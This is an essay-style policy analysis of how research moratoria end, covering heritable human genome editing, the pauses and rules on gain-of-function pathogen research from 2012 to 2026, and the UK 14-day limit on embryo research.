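In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) disabled the gene NANOG to learn what it does. They injected the editor into eggs together with the sperm, and 12 of 28 embryos reached the blastocyst stage, a normal proportion for IVF. The team then biopsied the blastocysts.

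- **Lost chromosomes.** They found no missing chromosome material at the sites they examined in 23 biopsies from five embryos.
- **Changes elsewhere.** At ten places where they predicted stray edits, the rate was 0.15% or less.
- **The intended change.** It appeared in 39 of 46 biopsies, or 84.8%. In 17 of these the edit had reached both copies of the gene. In the other 22, or 47.8% of all biopsies, it had reached only one copy or only some of the cells.
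- **Neighbouring letters.** Only two of the 12 blastocysts had the intended change and nothing else at the target. In the other ten the editor had also changed a nearby letter, which happened to have no effect on the protein.

The Columbia team, led by Dieter Egli, edited embryos at PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and at two genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. Slaughter (2026), in *Article Watch, August 2026*, reports that the team found no large deletions or abnormal chromosome numbers, but did find a few short insertions at the haemoglobin genes. Embryos stopped developing when the team injected the editor as RNA, but developed normally when it was injected as a protein. According to Scientific American, most of the edited embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells differed genetically from one another.

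This is real progress on the problem of damaged chromosomes, but the samples are small. If editing caused a chromosome loss in 45% of embryos, five in a row would still show no loss about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 edited blastocysts with no losses. At the success rate Bower and colleagues achieved, that would mean injecting about 700 eggs. Bower and colleagues also checked for stray edits only at sites where they expected to find them.

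Mosaicism is the harder problem. A single cell that missed the edit can give rise to a large part of the body, so an edit meant to prevent liver disease would fail if unedited cells formed the liver. Doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If ten of an embryo's 100 cells missed the edit and doctors tested five at random, all five would look correct about 58% of the time. The real risk of missing unedited cells may be higher, because doctors take the cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, and Bower and colleagues warn that these may not match the rest of the embryo. The 2020 commission found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before pregnancy.

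A moratorium that requires doctors to check every cell of the embryo they transfer is in effect a permanent ban, because that condition cannot be met. But regulators don't usually require such certainty. They could ask researchers to edit many embryos, take them apart completely and show that mosaicism is rare, then accept the same procedure for embryos that will be transferred. Researchers could also edit stem cells that can form sperm, check them, and only then fertilise an egg, so that every cell of the embryo inherits the same edit. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited human embryos and now works for the fertility company e184 Repro, thinks a well-funded company could solve mosaicism for particular diseases within a few years. He may be optimistic, but the problem looks difficult rather than impossible.

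The first approach would destroy hundreds of human embryos. People who object to that will reject both the experiments that could meet the condition and the use that would follow.

Some evidence about the safety of heritable genome editing can come only from children born after it. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that "the real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child". This is dependent learning, in Fisher and Hanemann's terms, so a moratorium can reasonably require enough evidence to justify a first attempt, but not proof that edited people live long and healthy lives. The three children born from He Jiankui's experiments provide very little safety evidence. Saha notes that some people take the lack of reported problems as a sign of safety, but the children are too few and too young to reveal a rare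 or late harm, even if doctors published their full medical records.

In November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that the case for prohibition is weaker if edits can later be undone, as *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports. In principle this is correct, because irreversibility is much of the reason for waiting. But undoing an edit would be another intervention that had to be shown to be safe, and it could not undo the harm a child had already suffered. Each descendant who carried the edit would also have to agree to the reversal.

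### Whose consensus?

Lander and colleagues write that consensus means neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and that national authorities must judge it as they judge public opinion on other complex issues. This excludes the two definitions that anyone could measure. The Australian Senate's two-vote margin for research cloning would presumably not count as consensus. Britain's House of Commons approved mitochondrial donation in 2015 by about three to one after a public consultation, and that vote might count.

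Critics can fairly say that a vague condition lets any determined minority veto lifting the moratorium, since opponents need only show that people still disagree. The 2019 proposal asks for consensus within a country, so no country or church could block everyone else. But a minority inside a country could still withhold consensus indefinitely.

A country could make the requirement for consensus less vague by setting a test in advance, such as a two-thirds vote in parliament after a citizens' assembly reports. The test would be somewhat arbitrary, and parliament may not represent the people most affected, including those with genetic conditions. It would still be better than letting ministers declare a consensus whenever it suits them.

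The presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society seemed to want a wider consensus. They cited the global implications and wrote in 2019 that "we must achieve broad societal consensus before making any decisions", according to NPR's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* (2019). If they meant worldwide agreement, no one has described how it could be reached.

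South Africa is trying a process close to the national one that Lander and colleagues described. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) recounts how the country's research ethics council added a section on heritable editing to its 2024 guidelines. The council withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. No country yet explicitly permits clinical use of heritable editing by law.

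At that meeting the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should cover the choice to edit. This would shift the burden of proof from people who want to edit, who must justify it under a moratorium, to the state, which would have to justify the restriction. A lack of consensus counts against editing under a moratorium, but it would hardly be a sufficient reason to restrict a protected choice. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, but the argument shows that the consensus condition assumes parents have no prior right to the technology.

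### Ten more years

On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing the makers and users of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They argued in *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) that nobody can yet make it safe, that the world lacks the regulations and ethical agreement to proceed responsibly, and that there is no compelling medical need. They also feared that a premature attempt would damage trust in all genetic medicine.

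The organisations have an interest in that last point because many of their members develop treatments that edit patients' body cells, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt those products. This may explain why they went further than Lander and colleagues, though it does not make them wrong about the science. They wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions, and anyone who pursued unsanctioned work to lose access to funding, academic credit, equipment and materials.

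The ten-year length appears to be based on a forecast. Bruce Levine, a past president of one of the organisations, said that the tools to make germline editing safe would not exist for at least that long. The forecast may hold for mosaicism, but a year later the two base-editing studies had weakened the objection about damaged chromosomes. The announcement left open what should happen in 2035.

In November 2025, after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* called for heritable editing to stay off limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. It says the safety evidence should come first from non-human primates.

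The primate condition is unusually concrete, but the time needed to meet it depends on the species. Macaques take about four years to mature, so a study that followed edited animals, their offspring and the next generation to adulthood would need roughly 13 years, longer than the moratorium. The same study in marmosets, which mature in about a year and a half, would take about six years. The organisations did not specify a species or a number of generations. They also warned that even good primate data would leave technical uncertainty about moving to humans and would not resolve the ethical concerns, so meeting this condition is necessary for lifting the moratorium but does not guarantee it.

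### Companies and enforcement

In August 2025, Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, became the first company to announce that it intended to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict", and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics was testing its technology in cells by September. Two other companies, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have similar ambitions.

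The companies accept some of the exit conditions, with commitments on safety and medical need. Preventive promises to publish its findings and to avoid clinical trials until the technology is proven safe, according to Business Standard (2025). Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States, on severe inherited diseases, under the supervision of an independent ethics board. Neither company's promises require a national consensus, and an ethics board can review a study but cannot decide that a country has reached one.

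Several prominent scientists doubted from the start that a moratorium could restrain people like this. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, and the geneticist George Church declined to support the 2019 call for one. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports their objections that nobody could enforce a moratorium and that it was unclear how long it would last or who could end it. The objections about length and authority are weak, because the proposal suggested five years and left the decision to each government. The objection about enforcement is much stronger, because a pledge by governments does not physically stop a clinic.

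Lander and colleagues replied that the pledge would still expose countries that broke it and encourage the others to police their own territory. They also asked clinics, universities and individual scientists to promise to report unsanctioned work. That promise addresses the failure to report in the He Jiankui case, though Lluis Montoliu, a Spanish geneticist, observed that none of the scientists who had known of the experiment signed the call. China punished He Jiankui only after the children were born.

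Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, wanted governments to add substantial penalties and to refuse funding, patents and regulatory review. The United States already blocks review through its yearly budget clause, which Congress could drop. Patent holders can also restrict use. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and related tools, forbids germline use in its written licences, although non-profit institutions can use the tools for internal research without a written licence. These measures don't reach a company that moves to a country with looser laws, so a moratorium will probably do more to delay heritable editing and shame those who attempt it than to prevent it. That may still be quite useful, because the procedure needs skilled staff, willing patients and a market.

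### Does a list of conditions invite use?

Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, objected to the word "moratorium" because to her it meant an indefinite halt with "no pathway toward possible responsible use". She preferred strict regulation that ruled out clinical use until scientific, ethical and societal issues were resolved. In practice this is very close to what Lander and colleagues proposed, and the disagreement was partly about how permanent the word "moratorium" sounded.

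Opponents of all heritable editing feared that a moratorium would provide a path to permitting it. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, collects their reactions in *One Week Later*. The centre itself wanted a binding international prohibition and regarded a moratorium as the minimum. The British campaign Stop Designer Babies called the proposal part of a procedure for manipulating the public into eventually permitting the practice. Stuart Newman, a developmental biologist at New York Medical College, argued that animal experiments had already shown that nobody can engineer embryos predictably, so there was no further evidence to wait for.

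Newman's claim is plausible for most enhancement but too strong for correcting a single well-understood mutation. The campaigners' worry is better founded. Once a committee has written down criteria, researchers can work towards them, investors can pay for the work, and each technical success makes refusal look more like prejudice. The scientific conditions are also the ones that money can help to meet. Companies are now paying to solve mosaicism, while Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, complained in 2019 that far too little had gone into public deliberation.

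But the absence of criteria didn't prevent use either, since the 2015 statement offered no detailed pathway and He Jiankui went ahead within three years. Written criteria at least allowed other scientists to explain exactly what was wrong with his experiment, and they give a regulator specific grounds to reject a company that has solved only the technical problems. They would do this better if the conditions on consent and purpose were as precise as those on off-target edits. In October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Eleven years after the first summit, no international body has the authority to decide whether anyone has met such standards.

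## Who judges the evidence: pauses on pathogen research

An exit condition has no effect until someone judges that the facts satisfy it. Whoever designs a moratorium therefore has to choose the judges, tell them what to assess, and decide whether they can lift the suspension or only give advice. It also matters whether the judges are the people whose work the moratorium stops.

Between 2012 and 2026, scientists and US officials tried several arrangements for research on dangerous viruses. They disagreed about gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Many such experiments are harmless, but in this debate the term means work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope this work will help them recognise natural viruses that could start a pandemic. Critics fear that a modified virus could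 escape or that someone could misuse the results.

### The researchers' pause, 2012–2013

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is often fatal in people but rarely passes between them. In 2011, teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had modified it so that it could spread between mammals. US and Dutch officials initially tried to limit what the teams published. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts who advise the US government, recommended leaving out key details. After seeing revised papers in March 2012, the board recommended publishing them in full, though its members split 12 to 6 over the Dutch paper.

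In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on any H5N1 work that produced viruses "more transmissible in mammals". CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious disease, quotes their letter in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. They wanted to explain the benefits of "this important research" and their safety measures, and to give governments and other organisations time to respond. In March they extended the pause indefinitely.

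The researchers' stated aims did not include finding out whether the research was too dangerous to do, and the letter took the importance of the research for granted. The researchers could also achieve much of their purpose by explaining themselves, whether or not they persuaded anyone.

By October the letter's first three signatories wanted the pause to end. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, pointed to careful safety reviews by experienced professionals. But official bodies disagreed about how much containment the work needed. A Dutch commission still considered enhanced level 3 containment adequate for Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people required level 4, the highest. Few laboratories have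 level 4 facilities, so the choice of judge could determine whether a laboratory was allowed to do the work at all.

The researchers themselves ended the pause in January 2013. They declared in a new letter that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. BioWorld's *Post discussion scientists end voluntary avian flu moratorium* reports that scientists were still not to restart in countries that had yet to decide on conditions for the work. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* notes that the United States was one of these countries.

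Fouchier defended restarting research outside the United States by saying that US officials could not tell when they would decide. "So, how long do you want us to wait?" he asked in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released new policies on 21 February, about four weeks later.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained in *Nature* that many influenza scientists had used the pause for "an academic exercise of self-justification" instead of seeking advice and listening. Herzog and Parson report that many people thought a small circle of insiders had dominated the debate. A risk assessment NIH had called for was unfinished, and most countries had no specific rules for the research. At the only meeting with broader participation, a past president of the Royal Society said lifting the moratorium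 was probably more dangerous than keeping it.

The researchers had several replies. They had discussed the work at meetings throughout 2012, including a two-day international workshop at NIH, and the World Health Organization had issued safety guidance. Their exception also left the decision to any government still considering the matter. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the Wisconsin team, told Science News that scientists could minimise the risk but not eliminate it, and pointed out that the virus was still mutating in nature. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the two disputed papers "hugely informative" about the threat from H5N1 and other animal viruses.

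These are good reasons to value the research, but they don't address Wain-Hobson's complaint about how the researchers judged it. Critics could speak at meetings, but nobody outside the group could rule that the aims were still unmet. The recombinant DNA researchers had also judged their own research at Asilomar, but a government committee adopted their rules the next day.

In the small model used earlier, if the possible loss is 100, a moratorium loses about as much value when judges approve harmful research as when they refuse safe research. If the possible loss is 1,000 and the chance of harm is still 20%, wrongly approving 8% of harmful research removes the entire value of waiting, while wrongly refusing 8% of safe research removes only 8% of it. This favours sceptical judges for research that might cause a pandemic. Many flu researchers would dispute that the possible loss is so large,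 or that the chance of harm is anywhere near 20%, and the judges would have to settle those questions too.

### The government's pause, 2014–2017

In 2014, several safety lapses were discovered at US federal laboratories. That October, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases, and asked privately funded researchers to stop such work voluntarily. The pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new federal policy.

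This exit condition was entirely procedural. Any new policy that came out of the process could end the pause, and officials did not set an end date or a level of acceptable risk. They expected the process to take about a year, but it took more than three.

The government divided the work among several groups:

- **Advice.** NSABB planned the assessment and drafted recommendations.
- **Risks and benefits.** Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote an assessment of about a thousand pages under a contract from NIH.
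- **Ethics.** The philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote a separate analysis.
- **Public discussion.** The US National Academies held two meetings at which supporters and critics of the research spoke.

None of these groups could lift the pause. NIH, which funded much of the suspended research, also paid for the risk assessment and provided NSABB's staff. This arrangement was still much more independent than letting the researchers decide, because the advisers came from outside the agency and published their reasoning.

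Gryphon Scientific compared modified viruses with natural ones but could not reliably estimate how often a laboratory accident would start an outbreak, because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Herzog and Parson had warned in 2016 that even critics of the research might be placing too much confidence in numerical risk assessment, since safety lapses and deliberate misuse are hard to quantify. The lack of data on human error supports their warning. A moratorium could have been a good time to collect such data, since studying errors in ordinary laboratory work doesn't require making a virus more dangerous.

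In May 2016 NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance based on NSABB's advice in January 2017. That December the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one at a time, and NIH lifted the broader pause, which had covered three groups of viruses.

Scientists had complained from the start that the pause was too broad. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, microbiologists who had served on NSABB, published an editorial in the journal *mBio* about its "vagueness and costs". According to Herzog and Parson, some researchers thought the pause endangered routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and efforts against an ongoing MERS epidemic. Others objected to any government interference in research.

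Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby defended a moratorium in the same journal. Theirs was aimed at research intended to create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, a much narrower category than everything that could be called gain-of-function. Defenders could also point to the small number of projects involved, which Herzog and Parson put at about two dozen experiments.

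The government's pause also let the head of a funding agency exempt a project if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The scientists who complained were partly right, because officials had stopped a good deal of work that they soon decided should continue. But the exemptions also limited the disruption to research.

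### Comparing the two pauses

| | Researchers' pause | Government's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain the research; give governments time to review their rules | Assess risks and benefits; write a funding policy |
| Participants | Mainly flu researchers and officials | Officials, outside advisers, consultants, an ethicist and speakers at public meetings |
| Evidence produced | Safety guidance and national reviews, but no finished risk assessment | A formal risk and benefit assessment and an ethical analysis |
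| Who ended it | The researchers who had started it | US health officials |
| Planned and actual length | 60 days; about a year | About a year; just over three years |
| Trust afterwards | Critics thought insiders had kept control | Critics accepted more of the process but objected to secret reviews |

Herzog and Parson think the influenza researchers mainly saw the public's fear as unfounded, and used their pause to instruct people while keeping control. The pause failed to achieve those aims, since a broader government moratorium followed within two years. But the 2014 safety lapses at federal laboratories also increased support for that moratorium, so a more open process in 2012 might not have prevented it.

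The government's pause did better on evidence and participation, but it lasted three times as long as planned, which is hard on young researchers with short grants. Some of the delay came from consulting more people, but the last eleven months were administrative, while the health department turned the White House's guidance into a procedure.

### Case-by-case review and the 2024 policy

Under the 2017 procedure, funding agencies referred risky projects to a group of federal officials in the health department. The group considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the work was ethically justifiable. It advised the funding agency, which made the final decision.

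The health department reviewed only a few projects in the following years. It approved further work by both laboratories behind the 2011 dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in 2019 that the reviewers had met in secret and that the department had not released their names or reasoning. Without the reasoning, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reviewers had applied the criteria or just trusted the applicant. The funder also chose which projects the reviewers saw, so they could not correct a mistake in that selection.

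The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan led the Biden administration to issue a stronger policy in May 2024. It required special reviews for more studies but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A department-level group would again review the most dangerous work, including research on extinct pathogens. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in a *New York Times* article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would still not get details about the risky projects.

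COGR, an association of research institutions, complained instead that the policy vastly expanded the number of agents and experiments needing review and placed substantial new burdens on universities. They had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The 2025 order and a new suspension

On 5 May 2025, the day before that date, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such research, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June NIH told grant holders to search their portfolios for these projects. It would terminate those run by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest "at least until implementation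 of the new policy", according to the NIH notice quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*.

The new suspension was broader than the 2014 pause, which had covered only three groups of viruses. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some researchers, including Lipsitch, cautiously welcomed the order. Several experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies that might be very useful.

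The 120 days ended in early September without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed. Unlike the universities, which had also been critical, he wanted tighter restrictions. There were also signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. If officials apply a suspension unevenly while they work on the rules, it can disappoint both its supporters and the researchers it stops.

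### The 2026 policy

On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the U.S. government issued *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaces the 2017 and 2024 policies and bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers seven kinds of outcome, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of extinct pathogens, where these could have serious consequences for society. It also covers creating mirror organisms. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

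Work that only might produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and can still get funding after four stages of judgement:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project falls under the policy.
2. A committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution, none with a conflict of interest, helps to assess the risks and benefits.
3. A single national board reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
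4. The funding agency decides.

Researchers therefore still judge their own case first, but they have strong reasons to be cautious. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project is not covered. Anyone who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This reverses the incentive of 2012, when the researchers stood to benefit from concluding that their work was acceptable. The policy may go too far. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

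The national board's title, "independent third-party review body", somewhat overstates its independence. Funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it alongside outside experts, and it cannot approve or veto anything. The Executive Office of the President must clear every agency's plan for carrying out the policy. But the board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. These requirements clearly improve on the secret reviews that Lipsitch and Inglesby criticised.

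The reviewers of 2017 could approve a dangerous project if its benefits were great enough and no safer method would do. The new board instead has to make sure that a project does not meet the definition of banned research. But a footnote to that definition says to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so it is unclear whether a very valuable experiment could escape the ban or whether the board should only check what the experiment might produce.

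Lipsitch, now at Stanford, made a similar complaint in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, saying that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology had a broader objection. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. The government answers that it still allows the development of essential medical products, and that in some cases the benefits plainly don't outweigh the risks. That is true of some conceivable experiments, but it doesn't help a researcher with a borderline project.

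Projects suspended under the 2025 order stay suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review system. The board was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for research institutions by 17 November, although another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the research as paused and NIH's requirements as pending.

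If officials miss these deadlines, the suspension continues. The same default kept the US government from funding IVF research after its Ethics Advisory Board closed in 1980. Here, the officials who must finish the review system belong to the administration that imposed the suspension, and they have already missed one deadline by most of a year. Researchers bear most of the burden of further delay. A better rule would have let each project resume after a fixed period unless reviewers found a specific reason to stop it, at least where the likely harm was modest.

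Some of the suspended work seems to fit that description. Huxiu reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy allows a faster review, within 30 days, only for research that is critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. Most of the tuberculosis projects will probably have to wait for the ordinary review.

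## Moving a limit in steps: the 14-day rule for human embryos

Since 1990, British law has required researchers to stop growing a human embryo in the laboratory 14 days after its creation began, or sooner if a structure called the primitive streak appears. Lawmakers set no deadline for revising this 14-day rule, unlike the US officials who suspended virus research in 2025.

The 14-day rule is a standing legal limit, not a moratorium, because it stays in force until Parliament changes it. But it resembles a graded moratorium in that licensed scientists can study embryos within the limit, which produces some of the evidence for deciding whether to change it. The latest proposals would also refine the rule by giving each project its own limit. The main difference is that Parliament never specified what would justify a change.

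### Why 14 days

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby, the British government appointed a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' briefing *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) describes how the committee chose to ask "how it is right to treat the human embryo" rather than when life or personhood begins. The committee's 1984 report concluded that the law should give embryos some protection, but not so much as to rule out research. The US Ethics Advisory Board had helped to establish the 14-day limit in a 1979 report, a year before the board closed.

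The Warnock committee gave two main reasons for choosing 14 days. The first was sentience, since an embryo at that stage has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. The second was individuation, since before about day 14 an embryo can still split into identical twins and so is not yet definitely a single individual. Then the primitive streak appears, a groove that marks the future axis of the body and the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells becomes the three layers that form all the organs. The committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

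The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has pointed out that "primitive streak rule" would be a more accurate name for the 14-day rule. The 1990 Act forbids growing an embryo once the streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by day 14, not counting time in frozen storage. The number matters because it makes the rule easy to enforce. An inspector can check a date, while two scientists could disagree about whether a streak had formed. Warnock's explanation, quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), was that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Anyone who exceeds the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

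Many other countries that permit embryo research adopted the same 14-day limit. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary from the Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute, argues that the rule earned public trust because it was clear and stable, and that any changes should be made carefully.

### The science reaches the limit

In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days after fertilisation. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos almost to the 14-day limit and then destroyed them. In 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics told members of the House of Lords that researchers now destroyed embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than any technical obstacle.

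That is true of the best experiments, but nobody knows how much further they could go. In a companion briefing on the science, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported that a few studies had grown human embryos for 12 or 13 days, without maternal tissue and without fully reproducing normal development. It found none that had gone past day 14, even in countries where this might be legal. Scientists have grown monkey embryos for about 27 days, but not reliably, and the method may not work for human embryos.

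The 14-day rule is partly a case of dependent learning. Researchers can improve their methods on animals and younger human embryos, but the only way to find out whether a human embryo develops normally in a dish on day 20 is to grow one for that long.

Researchers are interested in the period from day 14 to about day 28, which some call the "black box" of human development, because they have so little other material from it. From around day 28, they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or abortion, though access is limited. Before then, they rely mostly on animals, models made from stem cells, and old collections such as the Carnegie Collection, which dates from the late 1800s.

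### From 21 days to no fixed limit

People soon proposed new limits after the 2016 results. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, one of the scientists behind those results, thought longer cultures could provide critical information but said it was not her place to decide the next limit, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Next Station Stop*. The philosopher John Harris suggested 21 days, BioEdge reported. In 2017, however, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer cultures.

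Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* describes a second wave of proposals in 2021, when four publications urging a change appeared within a few weeks of each other. Some proposed a 28-day limit, while another suggested moving the limit by two or three days at a time, up to at least day 18. The stepwise approach is closer to how the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Researchers would learn at each step whether embryos were still developing normally before the limit moved again, but each step would also require another political decision.

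In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the 14-day limit from its guidelines, which many scientists follow although they are not law. It recommended case-by-case review of longer experiments, without a new maximum. This gave reviewers flexibility but removed the fixed limit that anyone could check, which was the feature Warnock had valued most.

Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, proposed a limit of four or five weeks, based mainly on need. He argued that researchers have the strongest case for using living embryos at stages for which they can hardly obtain miscarried or aborted ones. He therefore set the limit at the point where scientists have an alternative, rather than at a morally significant stage of development, which Warnock's committee had looked for. His limit could become shorter or longer as the availability of other material changes.

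### The regulator and Parliament

In November 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in the UK, recommended extending the 14-day limit. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said in *The Embryo and the Regulator* that there were good arguments for 28 days, the limit the Health Council of the Netherlands had supported in 2023. He added that researchers would still have to convince a licence committee that they needed a particular number of days, and would generally have to grow embryos for the shortest time that could answer their question.

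Only Parliament can change the limit, as the HFEA acknowledged. In July 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, replied that the government had "no current plans" to do so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the law on fertility treatment was adequate. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the regulator, the HFEA, introduced the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her motion asked the House only to "take note" of the subject, so it could not change the law. The HFEA argued in its briefing for the debate that much of the 1990 Act still worked well but other parts were increasingly out of date (*House of Lords debate*, 2026). Four weeks after the debate, the government told the Lords that it was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*, 2026).

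### The Nuffield Council's review

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, published a detailed review of the 14-day rule on 8 December 2026. The HFEA's recommendation prompted the review, according to The Week's *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research* (2026). The project was to take 18 months and had a grant from the research charity Wellcome, according to the Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs*.

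The project had four phases, covering the science, the ethics, public views and finally policy options. Sarah Devaney of the University of Manchester chaired a working group with members from science, law and ethics. The group gathered evidence through literature reviews, workshops and interviews, according to 许 (2026), *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes the public dialogue, in which more than 200 people took part. Of these, 129 came from 21 groups, including people often overlooked in research and people with relevant personal experience. About 100 others, chosen to broadly reflect the UK population, attended a Citizens' Summit of six sessions in February and March 2026. They heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, and discussed whether to keep the limit,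 move it or replace it with case-by-case decisions.

The organisers did not ask participants to vote on these options. At the end of the summit, participants instead agreed on five principles for any future review:

- The law should set a fixed limit. Most participants supported this, though they disagreed about where to put it.
- Research should have a clear scientific justification or potential public benefit, and should never continue to the point where an embryo could feel pain or be sentient.
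- Oversight should be strong and transparent, with diverse people involved in decisions.
- More patients should have the chance to donate embryos, with clear information.
- The rules should be stable but respond to important discoveries, especially about when sentience begins.

The working group considered a wide range of policies.

| Option | What researchers could newly study | Main difficulty |
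|---|---|---|
| Ban all embryo research | Nothing | It would end work that is now legal, including research on infertility |
| Keep 14 days | Nothing | The "black box" stays closed |
| 28 days | Most of the "black box" | Researchers might miss the end of neural tube closure |
| 30 days, with a limit for each project | Neural tube closure and early organ formation | It more than doubles a limit that many people trust |
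| 56 days | How organs interact, and how alcohol or a mother's infection affects them | Less public support, and closer to possible sentience |
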